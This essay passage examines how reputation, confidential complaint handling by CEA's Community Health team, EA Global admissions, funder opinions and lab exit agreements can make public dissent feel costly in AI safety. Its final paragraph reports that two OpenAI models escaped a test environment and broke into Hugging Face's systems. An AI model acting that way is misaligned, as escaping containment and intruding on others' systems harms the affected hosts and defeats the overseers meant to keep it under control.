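An unknown writer can publish a post without a degree, a referee or office space in Berkeley, and readers can judge the argument directly. A post also shows a MATS mentor how an applicant thinks, which the mentor may not learn from an application form that lists a referee at a safety organisation.

Newcomers to LessWrong have to learn how other users talk. The moderators warn that new users may get downvoted quickly, probably for breaking a norm or lacking knowledge that others take for granted, and advise them to read more before trying again. One of the three core texts they recommend, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, has about 660,000 words, which takes 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who has read all the recommended texts may sound more competent to other users than an equally able person who hasn't.

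Well-written posts are weaker evidence of ability now that language models can produce them. LessWrong's moderators review new users' first posts and comments and reject some of them. People need less evidence of ability from writers they already know.

Writing for the forums takes time and may bring little in return. One EA Forum author complained that a report he had spent five months on stayed on the front page for less than a day. People with research jobs can often write during working hours, but others have to write in the evenings.

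Posts also last for years, so a reviewer can read an applicant's old attack on the organisation she now wants to join. Votes are also less private than they look. If a comment that has drawn little attention suddenly loses 9 points, readers can tell that a senior user strongly disliked it, and may guess who.

A pseudonym reduces these risks. The writer who analysed community-building grants as AnonymousEAForumAccount could criticise, without giving their name, funders who had turned them down. Karma belongs to the account, so a pseudonymous user's vote counts as much as that of a named user with the same karma. Someone who splits their writing between two accounts could gain voting power, because one account with 5,000 karma has a strong vote worth 8 points, while two accounts with 2,500 each have 14 between them, though LessWrong bans people from voting with extra accounts.

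Gatekeepers have less reason to trust a pseudonymous writer because they can't ask former colleagues about her or check whether she has a stake in what she writes about. Some pseudonymous writers still become famous. Gwern, whose essays on AI are widely read in the field, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he lived on about $12,000 a year. His case shows that a writer can have a large reputation without much money, though it doesn't show that the pseudonym kept his income low.

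A pseudonymous writer who wants a job can message an employer privately from the account to prove it is hers. She then gets credit for her best posts, but the employer can also read everything else she has written under that name.

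## Confidential complaints, warnings and exclusion from events

A researcher's forum posts are public, but people mostly discuss in private how she treats others. Someone who has had a bad experience with a housemate may warn a friend, who may repeat the warning when someone else is about to hire the housemate. A whisper network is a group of people who pass on such warnings without accusing anyone publicly, and the person they are discussing may never find out.

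Paid staff also collect such information. The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) takes complaints about people in the effective altruism movement and decides how to respond. Many people in AI safety attend CEA's conferences or have worked for groups in the movement, so the team's decisions can affect their careers.

### What the Community Health team does

*Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) gives the fullest account. Julia Wise, a former social worker, has handled complaints at CEA since 2016. They range from needless harshness and dishonesty to sexual harassment and assault. Her team may do nothing, talk to the person about changing their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's events, tell other groups and organisations about the problem or, very rarely, warn the public.

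The forum version of Wise's post now has a note that some of it no longer reflects the team's practice, and it links to a confidentiality policy from August 2024. In October 2026 Wise led a team of three community liaisons, who took complaints, and an associate, who coordinated projects and internal systems. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the liaisons helped run ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, and wrote its framework for handling such problems.

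### What happens to a complaint

Someone with a complaint can fill in an online form, anonymously if they like, or write to a member of staff. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), staff then discuss with the complainant what they want to happen. The complainant may ask that nobody else on the team learn who was involved, or that the accused never learn of the complaint. They may also allow staff to give the accused a summary of the type of concern, or ask the team to act only if more complaints arrive. Staff sometimes ask for permission to do more, but accept a refusal.

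The team may still act against a complainant's wishes if someone is in serious danger. It did so once between 2015 and 2024. If several people report the same situation and only some want secrecy, it may use what the others said. It also has legal duties. Effective Ventures' *Privacy Policy* (2026) shows that CEA was still a project of the Effective Ventures charities in March 2026. If the accused works for them, the charities may discipline that person even if the complainant objects. To avoid this, a complainant can first email an assistant from a throwaway address to ask whether the accused works there, including a few other names as decoys.

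When the complainant allows it, Wise contacts the accused, describes the account she has heard and asks what they would add. She found that the two typically agree on the basic facts but interpret them differently. Wise, Low and Darnell give a mild example, adapted from real cases, in *Contact people for the EA community*, in which Marc left a conference meeting upset because Christopher had harshly criticised his career choice. With Marc's permission, the team asked Christopher to be more careful, and he sent an apology.

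When a complainant won't let the accused be told about the complaint, the accused can't give their side. Wise illustrated this with "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner said he had intimidated her during an argument. Someone from a place where he used to live said that several local groups knew him as pushy, and one person there complained that he had pressed to keep staying in their home after he was no longer welcome. Everyone who spoke to Wise asked her not to give Steve their names. When he applied to EA Global, CEA's main conference series, Wise told him that he couldn't come to any CEA event because of several concerns about him. When he asked what they were, she said she didn't have permission to tell him.

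In cases like Steve's, Wise often kept the person out of CEA's conferences and advised against giving them some roles, such as organising a group, though usually not research or writing. She sometimes told their local organiser what type of concern she had heard. She accepted that these steps are unfair if the concerns are false, and kept them as private as possible to limit the damage.

Sometimes the team does nothing even when a report alarms it, because any action would show who had spoken. Wise wrote that some universities break confidentiality in such cases, but that she wouldn't because people would then stop reporting. A minor complaint can still matter later. In another example from Wise and colleagues, Aisha reported sexist comments by a man called James and wanted nothing done unless others complained. Nobody else did, so the team took no action.

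### A year of cases

Wise also published short, anonymous summaries of the cases her team handled in about a year, roughly 2021. She counted 19, but the list has 20 entries. These are the main responses:

| Main response | Entries |
|---|---|
| Barred the person from one or more conferences | 2 |
| Removed the person from an online group | 1 |
| Spoke to the person without restricting them | 3 |
| Advised or informed a funder | 3 |
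| Advised organisers, an event host or people at risk | 6 |
| Helped the complainant avoid someone at an online event | 1 |
| Took no action or declined to help | 4 |

Only three of the 20 entries ended in exclusion. In one, the person had allegedly deliberately put someone in physical danger and sent them threats, and written messages appeared to confirm this. Wise spoke with both people before barring the accused.

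Two entries involve accusations of abuse that she rejected after making enquiries. In the first, she spoke to both people and concluded that the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong. In the second, she spoke to the accuser and someone else who knew the situation, and decided that the accused had made bad relationship choices but hadn't been abusive. Further enquiries, which the team had no permission to make, might also have cleared some of the people barred in cases like Steve's.

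The team wrote the summaries itself and left out details that might identify people, so outsiders can't check whether it judged these cases well. Wise thought the year was fairly typical.

### Whether funders and employers hear about complaints

Three entries involved funders, the same number that ended in exclusion. In one, a grantmaker had heard vague reports of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the reports to their source, found that the problem was smaller than rumoured and, with permission, told the grantmaker what had happened. In another, a grantmaker was considering a project that included someone who had publicly described lying during a mental health episode. Wise asked the person and their manager how they would handle a relapse, then told the grantmaker that her concerns were resolved. In the third, the team advised a funder about a grant that might have damaged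 its reputation, but the summary gives no further detail.

In the first two cases, the team's involvement probably helped the applicant. The rumour had reached the grantmaker independently of the team, and might have cost the person money if nobody had checked it.

Complainants and people seeking advice have a different worry, that the team may tell funders about them. A reader commenting on Wise's post quoted a May 2021 email in which Wise wrote that people asked for her impressions of those they were thinking of funding. She added that if someone gave CEA their candid complaints, "it's hard for that to stay separate from what funders hear".

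Wise replied that she would keep specific facts private if asked. For example, if a person told her in confidence about an addiction, she wouldn't mention it to a funder. But if the funder asked about that person's work, she would probably give a general idea of how well she thought they suited it. She wasn't sure she had ever based such an opinion on what the person had told her about themselves, rather than on her own observations and what others had said. She said she should develop a clearer policy. Another reader called the arrangement unsafe, because a report of a conflict usually makes everyone involved look a little bad.

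Wise's answer offers some reassurance to people who ask for her help, but less to people who are the subject of complaints. She didn't rule out letting what others say about someone, which includes complaints, influence her opinion. The 2024 policy lets complainants limit how the team uses their information, but it doesn't mention funders and gives the accused no say in who hears about them.

A staff member at EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote on the forum that the funds ask the team to review community health concerns about their grants. An older list of EA Funds advisers includes two members of the team, one of whom, Catherine Low, advised the Long-Term Future Fund. Her 2026 staff profile still describes her as an EA Funds adviser. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do not appear to have said publicly whether they ask the team about applicants.

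EA Funds joined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in the summer of 2025, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, so one organisation now both handles complaints and makes grants. In 2026 EA Funds also took over assessing grants to city and national effective altruism groups. The leaders of these groups handle complaints from their own members and may ask the Community Health team for advice. A leader struggling with a difficult case may hesitate to tell colleagues of the people who decide on the group's funding.

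In 2023 a forum reader objected to team members advising funds. The reader asked whether grantmakers would hear about a socially unaware person who made someone uncomfortable at an event without realising it, and why this should matter to an application. The team hears mostly bad things about people, because people don't report conversations that go well, so its impression of someone may be worse than they deserve.

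A funder sometimes needs to know about an applicant's past misconduct. Past harassment, for example, is directly relevant if the applicant wants money to run a residential camp for teenagers. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, another small funder, wants to avoid supporting people who might commit academic fraud or "create a hostile environment for intellectual inquiry", according to its *Our grantmaking process*. It can't apply that rule without asking somebody about the applicant's behaviour.

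Wise's distinction between jobs that involve a lot of contact with people and jobs in research or writing is a sensible way to decide what employers should hear. It is harder to apply in AI safety, where an independent researcher may later mentor fellows who depend on her for a reference. Wise was also unsure how to avoid making it too hard to hire people when talent is scarce without creating a culture in which people could get away with bad behaviour because their work was valuable. A lab or nonprofit with one irreplaceable expert faces the same problem.

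### Ordinary admission to EA Global

Most people who fail to get into EA Global have not been accused of anything. CEA has published the approval rates for several years. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Year | Applications | Approved | Turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 67.7% | 457 |
| 2021 | 1,768 | 91.9% | 143 |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76.0% | 1,440 |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76.2% | 962 |
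| 2024 | 3,460 | 84.5% | 538 |

The 2021 acceptance rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend online. Even so, CEA turned down about 143 applicants that year, while Wise's list for roughly the same period has two people barred from conferences for their behaviour.

One staff member reads each application, and one or two others look at borderline cases. They mainly ask whether the applicant understands effective altruism's central ideas and whether the conference would help them make progress in a useful career or help others do so. Applicants may disagree with the movement's usual priorities if they explain why. CEA is more lenient with experienced professionals about how well they understand the ideas, and it tends to reject people who mainly want to socialise. Reviewers may also look applicants up online or contact their references.

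A place at the conference is valuable because the event is for professional networking. Attendees book one-to-one meetings through an app and meet others by chance at meals and talks. Some senior attendees can offer mentoring or jobs. The Harvard experiment suggests that even one short session can lead to joint work, so a weekend of meetings could plausibly matter to a newcomer. In 2024 CEA spent about $1,600 per attendee. People who miss the conference can try regional EAGx conferences or online events, or email the people they want to meet. One forum commenter argued that anyone willing to meet an applicant at EA Global would also answer a message from that applicant.

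A doctor who applied to EA Global three times in 2021 and 2022 published an account of their rejections. They had joined the effective altruism movement in 2010 and chosen medicine partly because effective altruists then encouraged people to earn money and donate it. As a student they had led a campaign that, by their estimate, moved more than $2 million of a university's food budget to cage-free eggs. They spent two hours on their third application, and a well-connected friend recommended them to the admissions team. CEA rejected the application and declined to give feedback.

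The doctor thought of many possible reasons. CEA might care less about animals than it used to, or it might have labelled the doctor a troublemaker over a critical Facebook comment that had spread widely. The doctor might also have made a mistake by writing that they hoped to meet a romantic partner. They presented these guesses as examples of bad reasoning because they couldn't check any of them.

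CEA has said that it receives thousands of applications, that reasonable people could disagree with many of its decisions, and that it often has no useful feedback to give. It has also said that EA Global suits people who are deciding something other than how much to donate from an ordinary job. That may explain the doctor's rejections better than anything on their list.

The two kinds of refusal still overlap. CEA uses the same application process to screen out people who have caused trouble at earlier events or might cause it in future, and the Community Health team often advises on admissions. Wise told Steve that people had raised concerns about him, so someone who gets a standard rejection is probably not in his position, but an applicant who gets no explanation can't be sure. One reader of Wise's case list jokingly asked who else had recently stopped going to their local group and now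 feared that an entry was about them. Wise replied that anyone worried should ask.

### The argument over private warnings

People who defend private warnings usually begin with the risks to the complainant. Someone who reports a senior colleague may fear retaliation or an ugly public argument and, in a field with few employers, may have to apply for jobs with that colleague's friends. Courts are slow, and much of the behaviour that drives people away from a workplace or social circle is not a crime. Wise advises victims of crimes to consider going to the police but understands why some don't think it worthwhile.

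Private warnings can also reveal a pattern that no single complainant could see. Suppose a community of 1,000 people includes 20 who repeatedly mistreat others, and everyone has five close contacts. Each contact of one of these 20 people has a 30 per cent chance of reporting them. Each contact of anyone else has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistaken or exaggerated report. If all the reports reach one team, it could choose between two rules:

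| Rule | Repeat offenders restricted | Others restricted | Restrictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one report | 17 of 20 | 48 of 980 | 26% |
| Act on two reports | 9 of 20 | 1 of 980 | 91% |

Acting on a single report catches most offenders, but about three in four of the people it restricts have done nothing seriously wrong. Waiting for a second report nearly eliminates these mistakes but leaves more than half of offenders unrestricted. The numbers are invented, but any team that acts on reports faces this trade-off. This is why the team asks for small complaints that it doesn't intend to act on yet.

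The result depends on the two reports being independent. If both came from one rumour, the second adds no evidence. In a whisper network, a person may hear the same story from three friends and mistake it for three separate incidents. A team that knows who reported what is more likely to notice this. The accused could often help most, for example by pointing out that both complainants are close friends of his former partner, but he can't do that if he doesn't know what the complaints are.

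The strongest objection to Wise's approach came from a reader who commented on her post in 2023. He thought it very unwise to act against people who have had no chance to hear and answer the allegations. He argued that courts developed protections for the accused because secret accusations cause predictable harm, and that a community that allows them will eventually repeat that harm. He accepted that complainants fear retaliation, but said that everyone in a dispute does, including false accusers and people who have misread an ambiguous situation. He thought a community should act on such accusations with great restraint, if at all.

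Wise would have preferred an open process too, but she said that she sometimes has to decide without one and that doing nothing can also harm people. A ban from CEA's conferences is also a much smaller penalty than a court can impose. This defence is weaker for a private recommendation against hiring someone, which may follow them for years. Unlike Steve, they may never learn that it exists.

A commenter on the team's contact page described something similar. They wrote that the team had speculated about them with other people in their national group without contacting them, and that their work in effective altruism stalled for a long time afterwards. A member of the team apologised for the bad experience and explained that the team sometimes has no permission to speak to the person concerned, or can share only vague feedback. It is unclear from the exchange what the team had heard or whether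 it was true.

Defenders of the team reply that whisper networks would persist without it. A forum post titled *My life would be much harder without the community health* made this argument and added that, in the writer's experience, the team made those networks better. The post also defended privacy, arguing that not every conflict should become a public drama that consumes thousands of hours. The case of the grantmaker who had heard an exaggerated rumour supports the defenders' view. Whisper networks also don't reach newcomers with no friends in the field, who most need the warnings.

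Telling the accused more could partly meet both sides' concerns. The 2024 policy allows complainants to approve a summary for the accused. Even a summary like "several people say you ignored requests to leave their homes" would give Steve something to answer, though it might also reveal who had complained if only one or two people had ever asked him to leave.

Some groups allow appeals. Under the *Code of Conduct* of EA DC, an effective altruism group in Washington, a person has 14 days to appeal in writing to the board, which decides within 30 days. But the group may also remove anyone at any time without explanation, and someone who doesn't know the reason for a decision will struggle to appeal it.

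### The disputes of 2023

Two disputes in 2023 tested these arguments. In the first, reports of sexual misconduct by a trustee of Effective Ventures became public in February. He left the board and published an apology. The Community Health team had received reports about him earlier, and critics asked why it had tried to handle them itself instead of bringing in outside professionals. Effective Ventures was the team's parent charity, which made it harder for the team to be impartial, or to appear so.

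Low wrote that the charity's board had hired an independent law firm to examine both his behaviour and the team's response. The team also reviewed its own work. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects*, staff wrote accounts of what they had done, and Low reread the reports to consider how else the team could have handled them. The team showed anonymous versions of past cases to outsiders, and consulted human resources professionals, ombudspeople and an employment lawyer. The person leading the review didn't report to the team's usual manager during it. Neither inquiry had finished when CEA described them, so its account doesn't establish whether the team acted well.

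The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) later rules, described in *What does “community health” mean?*, cover this kind of conflict. Staff on the community health team try to hand over a case if the accused is a close friend, housemate, or current or former partner, or has funded them personally. If the accused is a board member, a superior or someone who controls a major source of the team's funding, staff consult CEA's leaders or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside opinion. This is an improvement, but those leaders may also know the accused. In 2023 the team considered leaving CEA to become more independent, but it was still part of CEA in 2026.

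The second dispute was public. In September 2023 a staff member at Lightcone Infrastructure published accusations that two former workers had made against a small organisation supporting AI safety projects. The organisation had asked for more time to send evidence before publication. In December it published a long rebuttal with supporting documents, and the two accounts still conflict.

Unlike Steve, the organisation knew exactly what its accusers had said and could answer each point. But readers, including potential funders and employees, had three months to form an opinion before they saw the full reply. Publishing an accusation doesn't guarantee a fair hearing unless the accused has time to respond first.

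### Complaints in AI safety outside the movement

CEA has less power in the parts of AI safety that have little to do with effective altruism. In 2023 the team considered moving more of its effort into AI safety. Its interim head explained that the field had many new organisations that might repeat old mistakes, that an unusual amount of money and power was flowing through it, and that some people in it had asked for help. She conceded that the team would have fewer ways to act there, since it can't ban anyone from an event it doesn't run.

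One forum reader feared that CEA would be blamed for harm it had little power to prevent. Another thought a controversial decision by a shared team could damage the reputations of both effective altruism and AI safety, and wanted the field to set up its own body.

The organisations that run shared offices and venues in AI safety each decide whom to admit, so someone excluded from EA Global or the London Initiative for Safe AI may still be welcome elsewhere, for example at a shared office in Berkeley. That is less likely if the organisations talk to each other. The Community Health team says it is especially interested in hearing from people who may face similar problems again, such as office managers.

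## Why disagreeing in public can seem costly

An office manager who warns another about an aggressive guest may also mention that someone else is difficult or attacks people online. Researchers know that gatekeepers talk to one another, so someone who wants to criticise a funder or a lab may worry about her standing with all of them, even if nobody has threatened her. The perceived cost of dissent is the loss a person expects from disagreeing in public, whether or not it would happen. Economists have studied communities that punish people without a court or an employer, and their work helps explain how people can come to expect such a loss without being threatened.

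### Punishment through shared information

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders sent goods to overseas agents around the Muslim Mediterranean, who sold them and reported the proceeds. The merchants couldn't watch the sales, so agents could steal the goods or report a lower price than they received. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) argues that agents stayed honest because anyone who cheated one merchant expected to lose the business of the others too.

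Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100 dinars, and each merchant's future business is worth 30 dinars to him. If only the merchant he cheated drops him, he comes out 70 dinars ahead. If five merchants hear about it and all drop him, he loses 150 dinars, 50 more than he stole. He can work this out himself, so nobody has to threaten him.

Letters from a synagogue in old Cairo describe the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader of Jerusalem. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abūn after a rumour spread that he had embezzled another Maghribi trader's money. Abūn complained to a former associate that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network afterwards.

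In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie reject Greif's account, arguing that the traders enforced their agreements through the courts and that none of his examples proves a coalition existed. In Abūn's case, they think someone accused him in court. Greif replies that the word in the original letter meant any place where people gathered. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements informally. So both sides think word of mouth could hurt a trader, but they disagree about how many people took part and how much the courts mattered.

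Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed when this kind of pressure can work among people who keep changing partners. He proved that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that others update systematically. A stranger then needs to know only the label. Kandori also gave an example in which people cooperate although each knows only their own experience. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that a person whose partner cheats them goes on to cheat every later partner, so others learn from being cheated that somebody has broken the rules.

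AI safety is closer to Kandori's case with labels. People in the field know who has worked at METR and who has lost a grant, and those with roles at several organisations pass this information between them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can observe one another's behaviour accurately.

Unlike a dishonest agent, a critic has broken no agreement, and gatekeepers may not want to punish her. But she can still lose a grant if a grantmaker reads her careless attack on a lab, decides she has poor judgement, and funds someone else. Her reputation may also be harder to repair than the agent's. Maghribi merchants usually took a dishonest agent back once he had compensated his victim, but a critic cannot restore people's opinion of her by paying compensation.

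### Five gatekeepers

Suppose a researcher publishes a criticism that two funders, two labs and a shared office will read, and each has a 10 per cent chance of disliking it enough to refuse her from then on. If they judge separately, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share one opinion, perhaps because they all ask the same trusted person, it is 10 per cent. The average number of refusals is 0.5 in both cases.

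Real gatekeepers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the five share an opinion half the time and judge separately the other half, the chance that all of them refuse her is about 5 per cent. The full range of outcomes looks like this:

| Gatekeepers who refuse her | Always judge separately | Share an opinion half the time | Always share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 74.5% | 90% |
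| One | 32.8% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Two to four | 8.1% | 4.1% | 0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Average number of refusals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When funders and employers share an opinion of a critic, she is more likely to lose nothing. Whether sharing helps or harms her depends on what she needs. Someone who needs only one job or one grant can withstand a few refusals, and her career in the field would end only if all five refused her, so a shared opinion is riskier for her. A nonprofit that needs money from both funders and access to both labs can be in serious trouble after one refusal, so it is safer if they share an opinion.

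Even if the gatekeepers share an opinion only one time in ten, the chance that all five refuse the critic is about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher than if they always judge separately. Adding gatekeepers, such as new funders, protects critics only if they form their own opinions. With ten gatekeepers, the chance that all of them refuse her falls to 1 in 10 billion if they judge separately, but stays at 10 per cent if they always agree.

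The percentages are hypothetical, and the example is incomplete. A shared opinion may be fairer than five separate ones if the gatekeepers have discussed the criticism carefully, or less fair if one of them dislikes the critic and the rest defer. Some gatekeepers may like the criticism, and a shared good opinion would help the critic with all of them. The example also includes only professional losses, but a critic who lives and socialises with colleagues may lose friends or a home as well.

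### Why people may misjudge the risk

Funders rarely explain refusals in full, so a critic who doesn't get a grant can't tell whether her criticism was the cause. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Coefficient Giving's AI governance grantmaking, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that the funder declines most of what it sees for a wide variety of reasons, and that most guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. He had an interest in saying so, but he also knew the real reasons.

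First-time applicants who blame a rejection on their public criticism are very probably mistaken. If 100 critics apply to a funder that rejects 90 of them on the merits and one of the remaining ten because of something that applicant had published, the criticism makes the difference in only one of the 91 rejections.

An established grantee who is refused renewal after publishing criticism has more reason than a new applicant to suspect that the criticism was the cause. If the funder would normally renew 80 of every 100 grants, but turns down one in ten of those 80 because of published criticism, it refuses 28 of every 100 critics. The criticism made the difference for eight of those 28, or 29 per cent. Neither applicant could tell from the refusal alone whether criticism was the cause.

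Bad stories also travel further than uneventful ones, because people have little reason to write to others about a debt that was paid on time. In a review of one of Greif's books, Faille tells of a Maghribi trader, Sumhun ben Da'ud, whose associate in Cairo failed to pay two of Sumhun's creditors. The creditors wrote to merchants around the Mediterranean, and Sumhun complained that their condemnations had "reached everyone".

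Suppose that 100 people in AI safety publish criticisms and two of them lose a grant as a result. Thirty people hear about each lost grant, while only one person hears about each of the 98 uneventful cases. People therefore hear about a bad outcome 60 times and a harmless one 98 times. A newcomer who judges by the stories she hears would put the risk at 38 per cent, when it was 2 per cent.

People can also underestimate the risk of speaking out because they can't see who stayed silent. Suppose 100 researchers with secure jobs each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious loss if they speak out, and 100 newcomers on short grants each have a 15 per cent chance. If the newcomers sense this and stay silent while the others all speak, an observer will see about two serious losses among 100 critics and conclude that dissent is safe, although it is much riskier for the newcomers. Someone who softens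 a draft before publishing it is even harder to notice.

### Whom or what the criticism concerns

The risk also depends on the target, because different targets control different opportunities.

| Target | What the critic may lose | What may protect her |
|---|---|---|
| A funder | Its grants, and work at groups that depend on it | Other funders, or a salary from elsewhere |
| A frontier lab | Jobs there, early access to its models, friends on its staff | Rival labs, and employers who value independence |
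| A colleague | References, joint projects, friends, sometimes housing | Witnesses who will speak for her |
| A popular research agenda | Mentors, co-authors and reviewers who work on it | A university post, or results that bear her out |

Coefficient Giving is expected to supply more than half of the field's philanthropic funding in 2026 and also advises other donors, so criticising it is risky. A critic may worry that its grantees will hesitate to hire her, even if the funder itself doesn't mind. Criticising a lab may improve her standing with people who think the labs are reckless. An evaluator such as METR takes a greater risk by criticising a lab, because it needs the labs' permission to test their unreleased models.

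A dispute with a colleague usually involves fewer people than a dispute about a research paper, but they know the critic well, and some of them may privately warn others about her. Other people also have less evidence to judge by, so they may side with whomever they already trust.

Someone who doubts a popular research agenda may need a job from the people she disagrees with. Dan Hendrycks, who called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided", runs his own organisation and doesn't need an interpretability researcher to hire him, but a new MATS fellow with the same opinion might need one as a mentor. Transformer also described a paper by researchers who thought that studies of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) risked repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They said that a small set of overlapping authors from one close community had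 written most of the studies. If so, a newcomer who agrees with the paper has few people working on scheming to ask for a second opinion or a job.

Popular research agendas can also lose support. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. A criticism that annoys potential mentors one year may look perceptive the next, but a researcher on a twelve-month grant may not be able to wait for opinions to change.

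### Habryka and Muehlhauser on criticising the labs

In a 2024 forum comment, Oliver Habryka argued that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, would not fund people whose public statements worried it. He wrote that it wanted grantees with "good judgement" about public communication, meaning they would not say strange or controversial things or annoy its potential allies. In his view, the funder would never state this condition, but people who failed to infer it would get less money over time, or none.

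Habryka thought that grantees could safely criticise OpenAI, because the funder's relationship with the company had collapsed after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him. He called criticism of Anthropic slightly risky. He thought it would count against a grantee to say that the company was harmful or should stop, but not to mix praise and criticism without taking a controversial overall position. He added that the funder had become more reasonable about criticism of labs, and that its caution about its own reputation did more damage in other areas.

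Habryka also warned that he was more likely to be wrong on this subject than on most others, because people who act to protect a reputation have reason to hide it. This makes his claim hard to test. A grantmaker that rejects a blunt critic, citing doubts about her judgement, might be punishing dissent or might have noticed that she is careless with evidence. Habryka also had a stake in the question as well as experience of it, since he runs a nonprofit that, by his own account, could no longer get money from the funder.

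Another commenter, who was more comfortable than Habryka with political caution, agreed with much of this, describing pressure on people around the funder to "stay in line" and a habit of checking with others before saying or doing anything. A member of the funder's staff rejected a similar complaint in *When should someone who cares a lot about GCRs decide not to work at OP?*, a forum discussion about jobs there. The staff member wrote that colleagues had spent a lot of time finding people to sign a public statement before its release, and that senior staff engage with junior staff's views and sometimes change their minds.

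Muehlhauser's November post was partly a response to such claims. He said the funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses any risk of global catastrophe. He thought labs were creating enormous risks, that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers, and that the funder's grantees criticised the labs too rarely.

Some readers doubted that the funder's staff and grantees often criticized frontier labs, so Muehlhauser followed up with about 30 links to such criticism, which a colleague had collected. He called them a convenience sample. They were mostly short posts on X from 18 accounts. A reader asked whether the funder had supported everyone on the list. Muehlhauser replied that it had never funded Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and that his colleague had included two of its journalists by mistake.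 He offered a critical post by another grantee in their place. The reader also questioned the inclusion of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, and Muehlhauser answered that the funder had supported the center before and would consider doing so again.

The list is good evidence against the idea that grantees can't criticise labs. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI wrote six of the posts, more than anyone else, and his organisation still gets money from Coefficient Giving. But Habryka had already acknowledged that measured criticism was safe, especially of OpenAI. To answer him fully, the list would need to include grantees who called for Anthropic to stop and then had their grants renewed. At least one link was to a critique of Anthropic's interpretability research, which is a narrower kind of criticism.

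The examples also don't include criticism of the funder. A critic in the same discussion guessed that attacking Coefficient Giving would hurt an applicant a little, and that attacking Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money, could hurt much more. In 2023, Coefficient Giving paid prizes to essayists who disputed its views on AI risk, but it had invited those essays, and they concerned its beliefs about AI rather than its conduct or its donors.

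### Exit agreements and publication review

Labs can also use contracts to discourage criticism. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, its exit documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

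A written threat of this kind is easier to deal with than a bad reputation. Employees could estimate what the penalty in the agreement would cost them. After the documents leaked, the public could see what OpenAI had done, and the company could withdraw the terms. A newcomer who fears that five gatekeepers will think less of her has no document to leak, and no one person can reassure her on behalf of all five.

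The case also shows that a threat can have an effect without anyone carrying it out. If OpenAI's account is right, no former employee had lost their equity. But anyone who kept quiet to protect their equity still gave up the chance to speak, and others missed information they would have wanted to hear.

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some of them wrote that they reasonably feared retaliation, given past cases in the industry. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, not to punish critics by withholding vested benefits, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the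 risks were not yet regulated. Even a broader law couldn't stop a hiring manager from privately thinking less of someone who had criticised a company.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances. He said that expecting this review affected which projects people took on, since there was little point in spending months on work that the company might not let them publish. He also thought the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

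He spoke anonymously because he feared professional retaliation, although he had already left his job. His former employer could no longer dismiss him, so he was presumably worried about what other people would think of him. His fear doesn't show that anyone would have retaliated.

### Signing together

Critics can reduce the risk by acting as a group. If a lab were willing to dismiss five people over a letter, a lone signatory would certainly be dismissed, while each of 350 signatories would face a chance of about 1.4 per cent. Outside gatekeepers would also learn little about any one of the 350 from her signature.

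It is hard to get the first names on a public letter. Granovetter, who studied how people find jobs, also described how one person's decision to join a group can depend on how many others have joined. Imagine ten employees who would all like to sign a letter. The first will sign alone, the second needs to see one other name, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten sign. But if the second employee is slightly more cautious and needs two names instead of one, she and the third employee wait for each other, and the letter ends up with one signature.

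Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. In it, they accused the US government of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival labs published a much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A copy of the signatory list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI,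 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure the next day, and Willison (2026) later quoted 1,324.

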